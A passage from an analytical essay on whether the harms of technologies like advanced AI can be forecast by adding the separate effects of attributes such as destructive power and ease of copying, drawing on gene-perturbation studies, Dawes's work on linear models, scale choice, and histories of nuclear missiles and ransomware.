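Biologists can come closer to combining two strong attributes by activating one gene in one cell, a second gene in another, and both in a third. An untreated cell serves as the baseline for the additive sum.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used an experiment of this kind on cancer cells, with 100 genes activated singly and 124 pairs activated together. For each pair, they compared the activity of 1,000 other genes with the additive prediction, which gave 124,000 possible interactions. They detected 5,035, or about 4%.

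They also tested whether seven deep-learning models could predict the joint results better than the sum. Each model learned from all the single activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The sum used no data on pairs, yet every model had a substantially larger average error than the sum across five random divisions of the pairs.

This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that deep learning could predict interactions. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2023) had reported that the GEARS model found interacting pairs much more reliably than existing methods. For four of five kinds of interaction, the share of correct pairs among its top ten predictions was more than 40% higher. Two years later, GEARS was one of the seven models that did worse than the additive sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and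 colleagues suggest that some of the methods in the earlier comparisons may have been particularly easy to beat.

A defender can argue from this that knowing interactions exist doesn't help a forecaster who can't predict which ones will occur, and that a bad guess about an interaction can be worse than no guess. The seven models were no better at predicting interactions than a rule that every pair of genes would leave the cell unchanged.

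The sum did better than its rivals, but it was still wrong wherever the genes interacted, and interactions were more widespread than 4% suggests. Pairs of genes averaged about 41 interactions across the 1,000 measurements, so a typical pair acted additively on most measurements and interacted on a few dozen. A measurement chosen at random would seldom show an interaction, but critics of composites choose yearly harm because they have reasons to expect an interaction there.

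The scale of measurement matters too. This study adds changes in the logarithm of gene activity, which is equivalent to multiplying the changes in activity itself. If one gene doubles some activity and another triples it, the predicted result is a sixfold increase. Most of the detected interactions between effects in the same direction fell short of the sum (2.3% of all measurements were below it and 0.6% above). A fivefold increase would count as a shortfall here, even though adding the raw changes would give only a fourfold increase. The success of this sum is therefore not evidence that the raw harms of two technologies should be added.

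*Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes* (Kuznets-Speck, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) reports a result less favourable to addition. Its model, CIPHER, predicts how a cell will respond to a change in one gene from the way genes vary together in untreated cells. When two genes are changed, the model includes a cross term that depends on how strongly those two normally vary together. In two datasets, the model with this term predicted outcomes better than the additive version in the vast majority of cases.

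However, Kuznets-Speck and colleagues fitted CIPHER to each pair's joint result by adjusting the strength of both genes' effects, and a forecaster would not have that result. The comparison is therefore good evidence that many pairs interact, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the interactions. They also found that the additive version beat the average of the separate responses overall, which supports adding attributes' effects over averaging technologies. The additive version's accuracy fell as more genes were altered at once.

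The largest of these comparisons is *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026). It covers 13 methods and 25 datasets, four of which include combinations of altered genes. When the separate effect of at least one gene was known, simple additive and linear formulas often beat the complex models. The large pretrained models also tended to underestimate the joint effect of a combination when it exceeded the sum of the separate effects.

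The same comparison shows that a high average score can mislead. In most datasets, most methods' predictions of gene activity after a change to a single gene correlated above 0.95 with the measured activity. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so a method can score well by predicting that activity will match the untreated cell's. Similarly, someone who predicted that no new consumer product would ever kill a million people would have an excellent record, but that record would be worthless as evidence about a product that might.

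### Why additive formulas work when factors interact

In *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave a reason to expect additive formulas to do well even where interactions are common. Each factor usually moves the outcome in the same direction whatever the levels of the others, a relationship they called conditionally monotone. An interaction can change the size of a factor's effect without changing its direction, and a formula that gets every direction right will usually put cases in roughly the right order.

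Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gives everyday examples. Graduate students with higher entrance examination scores tend to do better, whatever else is true of them. Psychiatric patients who score higher for paranoia are more likely to be psychotic, whatever their scores on other scales. Dawes and Len Rorer simulated various formulas that were conditionally monotone but not additive, and found that additive formulas approximated them closely.

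In an extreme case from 1961, researchers showed people ellipses that differed in size, elongation and greyness, and asked them to estimate each one's value. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were the three characteristics. Every term is a product, so the formula consists entirely of interactions. Yet the equally weighted sum of the three characteristics had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. The estimates of people who had received feedback after every guess had an average correlation of 0.84.

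Measurement error also favours addition. Dawes considers an outcome that is 1 if two inputs both exceed a threshold and 0 otherwise, which is about as strong as an interaction can be. With perfect measurements, the best dividing line between the ones and zeros has a sharp corner. As the measurements get noisier, the corner becomes a curve, and eventually the best line is almost straight. The interaction is just as strong as before, but knowing about it helps little when the measurements are poor.

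Additive formulas have a good record against human judgement in real predictions, which involve plenty of noise. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compares an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students with ratings that teachers gave the students later, and finds a correlation of 0.19. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of each student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. In another study, 29 clinical psychologists used a personality test to try to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the eventual diagnosis, compared with 0.34 for an equally weighted sum of the test scores.

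These correlations are modest, and even 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the teachers' ratings. The additive formulas came out ahead because the experts' predictions were even less accurate, just as the additive sum came out ahead of the deep-learning models because those models did worse. Dawes's explanation for the experts' results is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. For a composite analogue, this suggests letting experts choose the attributes and a formula combine them.

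Equal weights work well partly because moderate errors in the weights often matter little. Dawes points out that if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so two people who disagreed about which input mattered more would still rank most cases similarly. Dawes adds the condition that the inputs should not be negatively correlated.

Nuclear weapons are more destructive than software but harder to copy, so destructive power and ease of copying may be negatively correlated across past technologies. One forecaster might give destructive power twice the weight of ease of copying, while another does the opposite. If the two attributes have equal variance and correlation r, the correlation between the forecasters' scores is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). This falls to 0.5 when r is −0.5 and to zero when r is −0.8, where the two forecasters could rank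 past technologies in unrelated orders.

### A good ranking and a bad forecast

Critics of Dawes and Corrigan objected that correlation was the wrong measure, because some mistakes are more serious than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options. A university with a fixed number of places needs to know which applicants are better, and correlation is a good measure of how well predictions rank them.

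This defence is reasonable for admissions, but it doesn't work for forecasts of harm. Someone deciding which of ten technologies to regulate first needs a ranking, and an additive score might provide a good one. But a composite analogue is supposed to forecast how much harm one technology will do. A formula can correctly rank that technology as the most dangerous and still be badly wrong about the amount of harm.

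An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that technologies score 1, 2 or 3 on destructive power and on ease of copying, and that harm is the product of the two scores. Across the nine possible combinations, the sum of the scores has a correlation of 0.96 with harm, so addition looks nearly perfect. The table shows what additive methods predict for the technology that scores 3 on both, whose true harm is 9.

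| Method | Known technologies | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-fitting additive formula | All nine | 8 |
| Best-fitting additive formula | All except the target | 7.2 |
| Additive sum | Scores of (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 5 |

The correlation of 0.96 comes from the situation in the first row, where the data used to fit the formula already included the target. Forecasting advanced AI is closer to the situation in the last row. The ellipse experiment likewise tested how well the additive formula ordered ellipses of many kinds. It did not test whether the formula could predict an ellipse more extreme than all the others from a few that were extreme in only one respect.

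Dawes's threshold rule is an even harder case for the additive sum. If harm occurs only when both attributes exceed their thresholds, the baseline and both donors have a harm of 0, so the additive sum is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, however great the harm above the thresholds. Noise in the scores doesn't excuse this error. Rough scores may not show which side of a threshold a nearby technology is on, but they are enough to recognise one that is far above both.

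Conditional monotonicity still gives a forecaster a lower limit on harm. In the example of the four invented technologies, the software-like donor has a harm of 40. If more destructive power never reduces harm, a technology that is equally easy to copy and more destructive must have a harm of at least 40. A forecaster can therefore rule out the equal-weight average of 35 without knowing the size of the interaction. But monotonicity sets no upper limit. It is consistent with the additive sum of 60, the true harm of 100, or a harm of 10,000.

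The evidence for monotonicity is stronger than the evidence for additivity. Microsoft found no clear reversals, and when two genes each moved a measurement in the same direction, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found no case in which the pair moved it the other way. Monotonicity may hold less consistently for technologies, since cheap copying can spread protective technologies as well as dangerous ones.

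### The range over which experimenters vary factors

Interactions also look smaller when researchers vary factors over a narrow range. An engineer testing a glue might compare 180 degrees with 200, because nobody would use the glue far outside that range. Narrowing the ranges shrinks main effects roughly in proportion, but it shrinks an interaction much faster, because an interaction involves the product of two ranges.

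In the formula for the four invented technologies, the main effect of destructive power and the interaction are both 40. When the two attributes vary only from 0 to 0.1, the same formula gives a main effect of 2.2 and an interaction of 0.4, so the interaction falls from 100% of the main effect to 18%. An experimenter who worked only in that range could reasonably call the interaction minor.

Kuznets-Speck and colleagues similarly found that, in simulated gene networks, CIPHER's predictions got worse as they made the changes larger or altered more genes at once. CIPHER assumes that responses are proportional to the changes that cause them. The differences between a spreadsheet and a nuclear weapon in destructive power and copying cost are far larger than the difference between two oven settings, so experience with small adjustments probably understates how strongly these two attributes interact.

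Small interactions can also make the additive sum inaccurate if there are enough of them. Experiments often miss interactions that are small compared with the noise, and one missed interaction of that size hardly matters. But if a target is high on eight attributes and each of the 28 pairs adds 1 to its harm, the additive sum will be too low by 28. Interactions that mostly point in the same direction, as in the factorial experiments, will not cancel out.

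### Using the base rate

Experience from other fields is best treated as a starting estimate, to be adjusted using evidence about the particular pair of attributes. When two attributes both matter, the factorial experiments suggest about a one-in-three chance that their interaction will be large enough to notice. Critics can argue that the chance is higher for destructive power and cheap copying, because they have described how the two would reinforce each other. Defenders can answer that it is easy to invent a plausible story for pairs that turn out not to interact.

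The more often people can tell equally convincing stories about pairs that don't interact, the less the story should move the forecast. Suppose someone could tell a convincing story about 80% of the pairs that interact and 40% of those that don't. If 100 out of 300 pairs interact, 80 of those would have a convincing story, and so would 80 of the other 200. Hearing such a story would raise the chance of an interaction from one in three to one in two. Nobody has measured these two percentages for technologies, so the size of the adjustment is a judgement.

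A forecaster also has to decide how to report that chance. In the example of the four invented technologies, harm would be 60 without an interaction and 100 with an interaction of 40. If the chance of that interaction is one in three, the average forecast is about 73, which matches neither outcome. That is another reason to publish several forecasts instead of one, with a probability for each.

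## Whether a different scale or a causal formula removes the interaction

Critics measure the interaction between destructive power and cheap copying in units of harm. A defender of the additive sum can reply that this is the wrong scale. If the two attributes multiply each other's effects on deaths, their effects on the logarithm of deaths add. A forecaster could also replace the sum with a formula for how the attributes cause harm. Both solutions work in a simple case but have problems if the attributes also change how likely people are to use the technology.

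### Yearly deaths as a product

Suppose that a technology's expected yearly deaths are

yearly deaths = holders × chance of use × deaths per use

The chance of use is the chance that a given holder uses the technology to kill in a given year. In this invented example, it is 0.001 for every holder of every technology. Cheap copying raises the number of holders from 10 to 1,000,000, and destructive power raises the deaths per use from 10 to 1,000,000.

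| Technology | Holders | Deaths per use | Yearly deaths | Base-10 logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Nuclear-like donor | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Software-like donor | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Target | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 9 |

The additive sum of the yearly deaths is 10,000 + 10,000 − 0.1, or about 20,000, which is too low by a factor of 50,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, which rises by 1 whenever deaths rise tenfold, the sum is 4 + 4 − (−1) = 9. This converts back to a billion deaths, the correct figure.

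Taking logarithms removes the interaction because it turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of yearly deaths is the sum of the logarithms of the number of holders, the chance of use, and the deaths per use. Cheap copying changes only the number of holders and destructive power changes only the deaths per use, so neither attribute affects how much the other adds to the logarithm.

Changing the scale doesn't help the weighted average. Both donors cause 10,000 deaths a year, so their average is 10,000 on any scale.

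Even the multiplicative formula fails at large values. With 100 million holders, it would give 100 billion deaths a year, about 12 times the world's population. As deaths approached the world's population, the combined effect of two attributes would start to fall below the product of their separate effects.

### When deterrence reverses an effect

The example gives each of ten governments the same chance of use as each of a million private owners. If deterrence instead cuts that chance to one in a billion for the nuclear-like donor's ten holders and leaves it at one in a thousand for everyone else, the nuclear-like donor causes 10 × 0.000000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.

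Destructive power then lowers yearly deaths from 0.1 to 0.01 when holders are few, and raises them from 10,000 to a billion when holders are many. The sum of the logarithms falls to 4 + (−2) − (−1) = 3, or 1,000 deaths, which is too low by a factor of a million. Adding the deaths themselves gives about 10,000, which is still too low by a factor of 100,000.

No other order-preserving scale would do better. On any such scale, the additive forecast is the software-like donor's score plus the difference between the nuclear-like donor's score and the baseline's. That difference is negative because the nuclear-like donor now causes fewer deaths than the baseline. The forecast is therefore below the software-like donor's 10,000 deaths, but the true number is a billion.

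### Removable and non-removable interactions

The psychologists Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes the factors' effects additive. When each factor has two levels, an interaction is clearly non-removable if one factor's effect reverses depending on the level of the other, as the effect of destructive power does under deterrence.

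A 100-kilometre drive illustrates a removable interaction. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h adds as much speed as going from 60 to 70, but it saves 30 minutes rather than about 14. The effects therefore add when the driver measures speed and interact when the driver measures time.

A factor can also have no effect at one level of the other factor, which is a borderline case. Dawes's threshold rule is an example, and changing the scale can't correct the additive sum's forecast of zero harm there.

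In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, and the share they recall falls faster in one condition than in the other. The share recalled is only an indicator of how much information remains in memory. Depending on the curve that relates recall to remaining information, the same results could mean that people in the first condition lose information faster than, as fast as or more slowly than people in the second.

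Researchers often overlook that a change of scale can remove some interactions. When Wagenmakers and colleagues checked all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a 2008 volume of a psychology journal, they classified only four as clearly non-removable. Most of the others were borderline. In their questionnaire of 100 psychology students and staff, only four people recognised a removable interaction as removable.

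A defender of composites could take this as a sign that many apparent interactions come from the choice of scale, but removing an interaction is useful only if it leads to a better forecast. Psychologists worry about scales because they want to draw conclusions about memory, which they can't observe directly. A forecaster of harm usually cares about deaths themselves, and Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to interpreting an interaction in the observed outcome. In the version without deterrence, the technology with both attributes kills a billion people a year on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

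### Choosing the scale before knowing the answer

There is always a scale on which four outcomes add up, provided that neither attribute's effect disappears or changes direction. The four invented technologies in the earlier example had harms of 10, 30, 40 and 100. If a forecaster scores these harms as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, which is the target's score.

But the same trick would work if the target's harm were 41 or 10 million, since the forecaster could give that harm a score of 3 instead. The claim that the attributes add on some scale therefore rules out almost nothing. A forecaster has to choose the scale before knowing the target's harm. In this example, adding the harms gives 60 and adding their logarithms gives 120. Adding their seventh roots gives 99.7, which is almost perfect, but nobody would have chosen them in advance.

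Testing more cases can show that no change of scale removes the interaction. Loftus describes one such test, double cancellation, which needs three levels of each factor. The table relabels one of his examples as the harm from nine technologies.

| | Low copying | Medium copying | High copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low power | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| Medium power | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| High power | 50 | 70 | 90 |

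More of either attribute always means more harm here, so neither effect reverses, but no order-preserving scale can make the attributes add. Suppose one did, so that each harm became a score for power plus a score for copying. High power plus medium copying would have to exceed medium power plus high copying, because the harms are 70 and 65. Medium power plus low copying would have to exceed low power plus medium copying, because the harms are 45 and 35. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms implies that high power plus low copying exceeds low power plus high copying. But those harms are 50 and 55, which is the opposite order.

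This test suits historical evidence because it needs only a ranking of harms and doesn't use a technology that is high on both attributes, which forecasters lack. But it needs a very destructive technology that is moderately easy to copy and a moderately destructive one that is very easy to copy, and those are scarce too. The technologies would also have to be alike in other respects.

Economists face the same problem in difference-in-differences, which uses the same arithmetic as the additive sum. The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that it is often unclear whether to use, for example, insurance rates or their logarithms.

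Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the choice of scale makes no difference. In essence, the population must consist of two parts, each of which responds to only one of the two factors. In their example, younger workers' earnings change over time but are the same in both groups being compared, while older workers' earnings differ between the groups but stay the same over time. For technologies, some deaths would have to depend only on destructive power and the others only on ease of copying, but critics of composites expect the worst incidents to depend on both.

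Roth and Sant'Anna also found a way to detect some cases in which the scale matters. If the sum worked on every scale, it would also work for the number of people at each wage. They tested this on American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015. The sum implied an impossible negative number of workers earning between about $5 and $7 an hour, so a researcher would have to justify a particular scale. When they started from 2010 instead, they found no clear sign of the problem, though that doesn't prove that the sum would work on every scale.

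### How well logarithms do in practice

The best reason to choose logarithms in advance is a belief that the outcome is a product and that each attribute changes a different factor. Otherwise, the evidence for using them is mixed. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey took logarithms of 107 sets of results from the factorial experiments they had collected. This made the pattern of effects simpler in 13 sets, more complicated in 28, and no different in the other 66.

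That result may not carry over to technologies. Most experiments cover a narrow range, over which a logarithm is almost a straight line, so they barely test the choice of scale. The midpoint between 100 and 110, for example, is 105 on the ordinary scale and 104.9 on the logarithmic one. The choice matters far more for technologies. In the invented example, the midpoint between 0.1 and 1,000,000,000 deaths is 500 million on the ordinary scale and 10,000 on the logarithmic one.

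*Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* compared the two scales on 2,091 breast cancer patients who had received neither hormone treatment nor chemotherapy. It predicted how long some patients with better prospects than average would live, using composites of the other patients. Composites built on the logarithm of survival time did substantially worse than ordinary ones. Medical researchers often assume that patient characteristics add on the logarithmic scale, so even a common assumption about scale may not be safe.

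Converting back from logarithms can also bias the forecast. The same paper shows that a weighted average of logarithms tends to underestimate the average outcome, even when the attributes do add on that scale. The additive sum can overestimate it, because the sum is noisier. Suppose the correct logarithm is 9, or 1 billion deaths, but errors in the records make the sum 8 half the time and 10 the other half. The forecasts are then 100 million and 10 billion deaths, which average about five times the true number.

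The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so a forecaster would have to replace the nuclear record of no deaths in war with a small number, such as 0.01 deaths a year. Choosing 0.001 instead would make the forecast for the target a tenth as large, although the historical record would be the same.

### Taking each factor from a different donor

A forecaster who trusts the formula for yearly deaths doesn't need the additive sum. They can take the deaths per use from nuclear history and the number of holders from software history. Multiplying these by a 0.001 chance of use gives a billion deaths a year, which is correct in both versions of the example. Each donor contributes only the factor in which it resembles the target, at its full value, and the forecaster doesn't have to choose a baseline technology.

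*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI risk. It multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts what that product would be without AI. If AI doubled only the number of attacks or only their chance of success, harm would rise by 100%. If it doubled both, harm would rise by 300%. The formula therefore accounts for the interaction without a separate estimate of its size.

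*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a framework by Perrier that uses "lookalike distributions" from other domains when data are scarce. This is similar to choosing a donor for each factor.

Splitting a forecast into factors makes mistakes easier to find. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and their rationales. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer, in a field with many past incidents. A false figure for the chance that a private owner would use a nuclear-scale weapon would be much harder to spot.

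The same paper warns that if experts imagine different mechanisms when they estimate different steps, the product may not describe any coherent scenario. Taking estimates from different donors can cause the same problem. A forecaster who took the number of holders from software and the chance of use from nuclear weapons would be describing a million private owners, each as cautious as a nuclear-armed government.

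The number of holders may not carry over either, because governments would try to restrict a program that could destroy a city. Deaths per use probably carry over best, since they depend more on physics or biology than on who the holder is. But a government with many warheads could do more damage in one attack than a person with a single copy.

Errors also multiply, so if each of three factors is ten times too low, the forecast is a thousand times too low. This is a reason to publish a range for each factor, but not to prefer a weighted average, in which the same uncertainty is harder to see.

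### The chance of use

When the example includes deterrence, the result depends on where the forecaster gets the chance of use. In the table, the number of holders comes from software, the deaths per use come from nuclear weapons, and only the chance of use varies.

| Source of the chance of use | Chance per holder per year | Forecast of yearly deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear-like donor | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
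| Average of the donors' logarithms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ordinary average of the donors | About 1 in 2,000 | About 500,000,000 |
| Software-like donor | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The forecasts differ a millionfold, and the dispute about which scale to average on recurs within a single factor of the formula. The software-like donor gives the right answer only because the example assumes that a million owners of a terrible weapon would be as quick to use it as owners of a harmless one. Real owners might be far more reluctant to kill a million people than to cause minor damage. They might also feel less restraint than a government that expects retaliation. Neither donor's history shows how these two influences would combine.

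Nuclear history doesn't determine the chance of use even for nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have had these weapons for roughly 500 years in total, counting each state's years separately, and none has used one in war since 1945. If each state had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using one in any given year, there would still be about a 61% chance of no use over that period. If the annual chance were one in a billion, no use would be almost certain. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

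This uncertainty also affects whether a change of scale can remove the interaction. With ten holders and a million deaths per use, destructive power lowers expected harm only if the chance of use is below 1 in 100 million. Above that, there is no reversal, and some scale would make the attributes add. The historical record is far too short to show that expected harm is that low, although its zero deaths look like a reversal.

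The probability assigned to an event that has never happened depends partly on statistical philosophy. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, may put the chance at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and gets a figure above zero. A chance of zero would mean forecasting no deaths even for a technology with a million holders, so the Bayesian approach is more sensible here. But when there is almost no record, the Bayesian estimate depends mostly on the prior.

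The same paper shows that the chance also depends on how the forecaster defines the event: it can be small for a single interaction with an AI system and much larger for all interactions in a year. In the example without deterrence, a chance of 0.001 per holder means about a 1% chance that at least one of ten holders uses the technology in a year. With a million holders, it means about 1,000 uses a year, so a small error in the chance per holder, which would hardly matter for ten governments, could mean hundreds of extra attacks.

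The most detailed attempt to apply such a formula to AI has run into the same difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, starting from historical estimates without AI. In the one model that nine human experts assessed, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. But people's willingness to attack affects both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes.

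Their method works best when AI changes a kind of attack that already happens. They give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, which they assume doesn't happen now. The historical numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, so multiplying them by any effect of AI still gives zero. The estimate then needs new absolute values, and they acknowledge that justifying those is a different problem from estimating a relative change.

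Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, had to make a similar choice. Sotos considers what would happen if biotechnology gave thousands or millions of people the power to end civilisation. The model has two parameters, one for the spread of biotechnology and one for psychological and social factors. Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to inform the first, but assumed values for the second. Even with optimistic values, the model gives civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. That forecast depends on an assumption about how people would behave with a power that has never been so widely held.

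## What happened when separate attributes were joined in one technology

Inventors and criminals have sometimes joined two attributes that had previously existed apart, so forecasters can compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. In factorial experiments, about a third of the pairs in which both factors mattered had a noticeable interaction. Missiles, ransomware, biological weapons and AI-assisted hacking give some idea of whether technologies behave similarly, though the records for all four are incomplete.

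Each comparison needs a technology with neither attribute, one with each attribute alone, and one with both. The table lists the closest candidates.

| Outcome | Neither attribute | One attribute alone | The other alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one weapon destroys its target | Fission bomb on a bomber | Thermonuclear bomb on a bomber | Fission warhead on a long-range missile | Thermonuclear warhead on a long-range missile |
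| Yearly income from extortion | Blackmail paid in cash | Extortion software paid by post | Blackmail paid in cryptocurrency | Extortion software paid in cryptocurrency |
| Yearly deaths from deliberate use | A mild germ that doesn't spread | Anthrax, which hardly ever spreads between people | A mild germ that spreads | Smallpox or plague |
| Number of cyberattacks | Hackers with ordinary tools | Automated attack software with costly AI models | Cheap AI models without attack software | Automated attack software with cheap AI models |

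### Thermonuclear warheads on ballistic missiles

By the end of 1945 the United States had atomic bombs, and its officers had seen Germany's V-2, a ballistic missile that nobody could stop in flight. The United States did not put a nuclear warhead on a missile that could reach the Soviet Union until the late 1950s. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, attributes the slow start mainly to the limited power of early atomic bombs and the technical difficulty of long-range missiles.

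Early atomic bombs, which worked by splitting heavy atoms (fission), had to land close to a target to destroy it. The guidance systems of the time could not place a missile that precisely over 5,000 miles. The air force required an accuracy of 1,500 feet for Atlas, its first intercontinental missile.

Thermonuclear weapons, which also fuse light atoms, are far more powerful than fission weapons. The first device, tested in November 1952, had more than 800 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed 82 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry. In March 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told air force advisers that a bomb weighing less than a ton could reach one megaton by 1960. That was about fifty times the force of the warhead originally planned for Atlas.

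A committee chaired by von Neumann reported in February 1954 that the warhead might weigh only 1,500 pounds, half the earlier figure, and that the air force could relax the accuracy requirement to at least two, and probably three, nautical miles. The new limit was 8 to 12 times the old one. Bernard Schriever, the general who led the missile programme, later estimated that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Atlas as built weighed a quarter of that and had three engines.

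A simple calculation shows how yield and missile delivery could interact. Suppose a fission warhead must land within 1,500 feet of its target to destroy it, and a thermonuclear one within two nautical miles. Half of all missiles land within two nautical miles, and half the bombs from a bomber that gets through land within 500 feet. If misses follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, the chances of destroying the target are as follows.

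| | Fission | Thermonuclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bomber | 99.8% | 100% |
| Missile | 1% | 50% |

Adding the separate effects gives the thermonuclear missile about a 1% chance of success (100 + 1 − 99.8), but its actual chance is 50%. Extra yield barely helps a bomber that already hits its target, but it raises an inaccurate missile's chance from near zero to about even.

The result depends on the bomber's assumed accuracy. If half of its bombs landed within 1,500 feet instead of 500, it would succeed with a fission bomb only 50% of the time. The additive sum would then be 51%, almost exactly right. In 1945, single fission bombs dropped by aircraft devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a bomber's chances against a city probably had little room to improve. For this outcome, the combination probably exceeded the additive sum.

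Greater yield can't account for the whole change in the accuracy requirement. The reach of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so fifty times the yield extends the reach only about 3.7 times, to about 5,500 feet. Either the committee also accepted a lower chance of destroying the target, or the old requirement was stricter than necessary. With a reach of 5,500 feet, the missile would succeed 13% of the time, still well above 1%.

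The missile also depended on a third attribute, the shape of its warhead. Pointed warheads overheated as they fell back through the atmosphere. In 1952 the engineer Julian Allen found that a blunt shape would create a shock wave that carried much of the heat away. If every warhead had burned up on the way down, greater yield would not have improved a missile's chance of destroying its target. The interaction between yield and missile delivery therefore depended on warhead shape, and a forecaster who looked only at pairs of attributes would have missed this.

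Historians disagree about how much the lighter, more powerful warhead mattered. Edmund Beard called it a "false issue", because fission weapons were getting lighter too and air force staff resisted missiles for other reasons. Gainor replies that Beard ignored the much greater power of thermonuclear weapons, which allowed the air force to accept less accurate missiles. Bair, in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, agrees that these weapons helped make the missiles possible but also points to competition with crewed bombers for money and missions. A forecaster who used the deployment date as the outcome would have to separate the effects of the warhead's weight and power from those of air force politics.

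This case provides no evidence about yearly deaths, the outcome that most worries critics of composites, because no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945.

### Extortion software and cryptocurrency

In 1989 the American biologist Joseph Popp posted 20,000 floppy disks to health researchers around the world. According to WGBH's *The Strange History of Ransomware* (2017), the disks appeared to contain a survey about the risk of catching AIDS. After a fixed number of restarts, a program on the disk locked the computer and printed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama.

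Popp's exact income is unknown, but Barracuda MSP's *Tech Time Warp* suggests that it was small, because file recovery tools soon became available. Even if all 20,000 recipients had paid $189, the total would have been about $3.8 million.

Ransomware criminals now demand payment in cryptocurrency, which lets them collect large sums from abroad within minutes and without a bank. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) totals the suspicious payments that American financial institutions reported to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. Payments came to about $2.4 billion from 2013, when ransomware was first reported, to the end of 2021. They came to more than $2.1 billion from 2022 to 2024, with a peak of about $1.1 billion in 2023. In the later period, 97% of the reported payments were in bitcoin.

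These totals are rough because they include attempted payments and omit unreported ones. FinCEN also gives a lower figure of $1.56 billion for 2013 to 2021. But the gap between 1989 and 2023 is too large for such errors to explain. The 2023 total is about 290 times the most that Popp could have collected, or more than 100 times after adjusting for inflation.

Cryptocurrency and extortion software together probably had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For the effects to be only additive, cryptocurrency would have had to add about $1 billion a year to the income of blackmailers who used no extortion software. FinCEN's figures don't cover these blackmailers, but an increase that large seems unlikely.

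It is much harder to say how much of the increase came from the combination, because other things changed between 1989 and 2013. Popp's program was poorly designed for extortion. History of Information's *Dr. Joseph Popp Writes the AIDS Trojan Horse* explains that it encrypted only the names of files and that victims could extract the key from the program itself, so they had no need to pay. In 1989, an attacker also couldn't reach a hospital or a bank over the internet. The median payment in 2023 was $175,000, more than 900 times what Popp asked for, partly because attackers now target organisations that can't function without their computers.

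Payments also rose sharply when criminals already had both attributes. They averaged between about $170 million and $270 million a year from 2013 to 2021, depending on which of FinCEN's totals is right, and about $700 million a year from 2022 to 2024. Cryptocurrency was available throughout, so something else must have made payments two and a half to four times as high. A fairer comparison would use extortion software from just before 2013, when some victims paid with prepaid vouchers, but FinCEN's series doesn't go back that far.

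The choice of outcome can also create an interaction. If the forecaster counts only ransomware payments, criminals without extortion software earn zero by definition, however they are paid. Cryptocurrency alone then has no effect, so its entire effect on ransomware counts as an interaction. Counting all income from extortion avoids this, but nobody has collected those figures for all four combinations.

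### Contagious biological weapons

A contagious biological weapon is both deadly and self-copying, so it seems to be the most useful historical analogue for forecasting advanced AI, but its recorded use is limited. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and historians' estimates of the death toll vary widely. There has been no confirmed use of a contagious weapon in war since.

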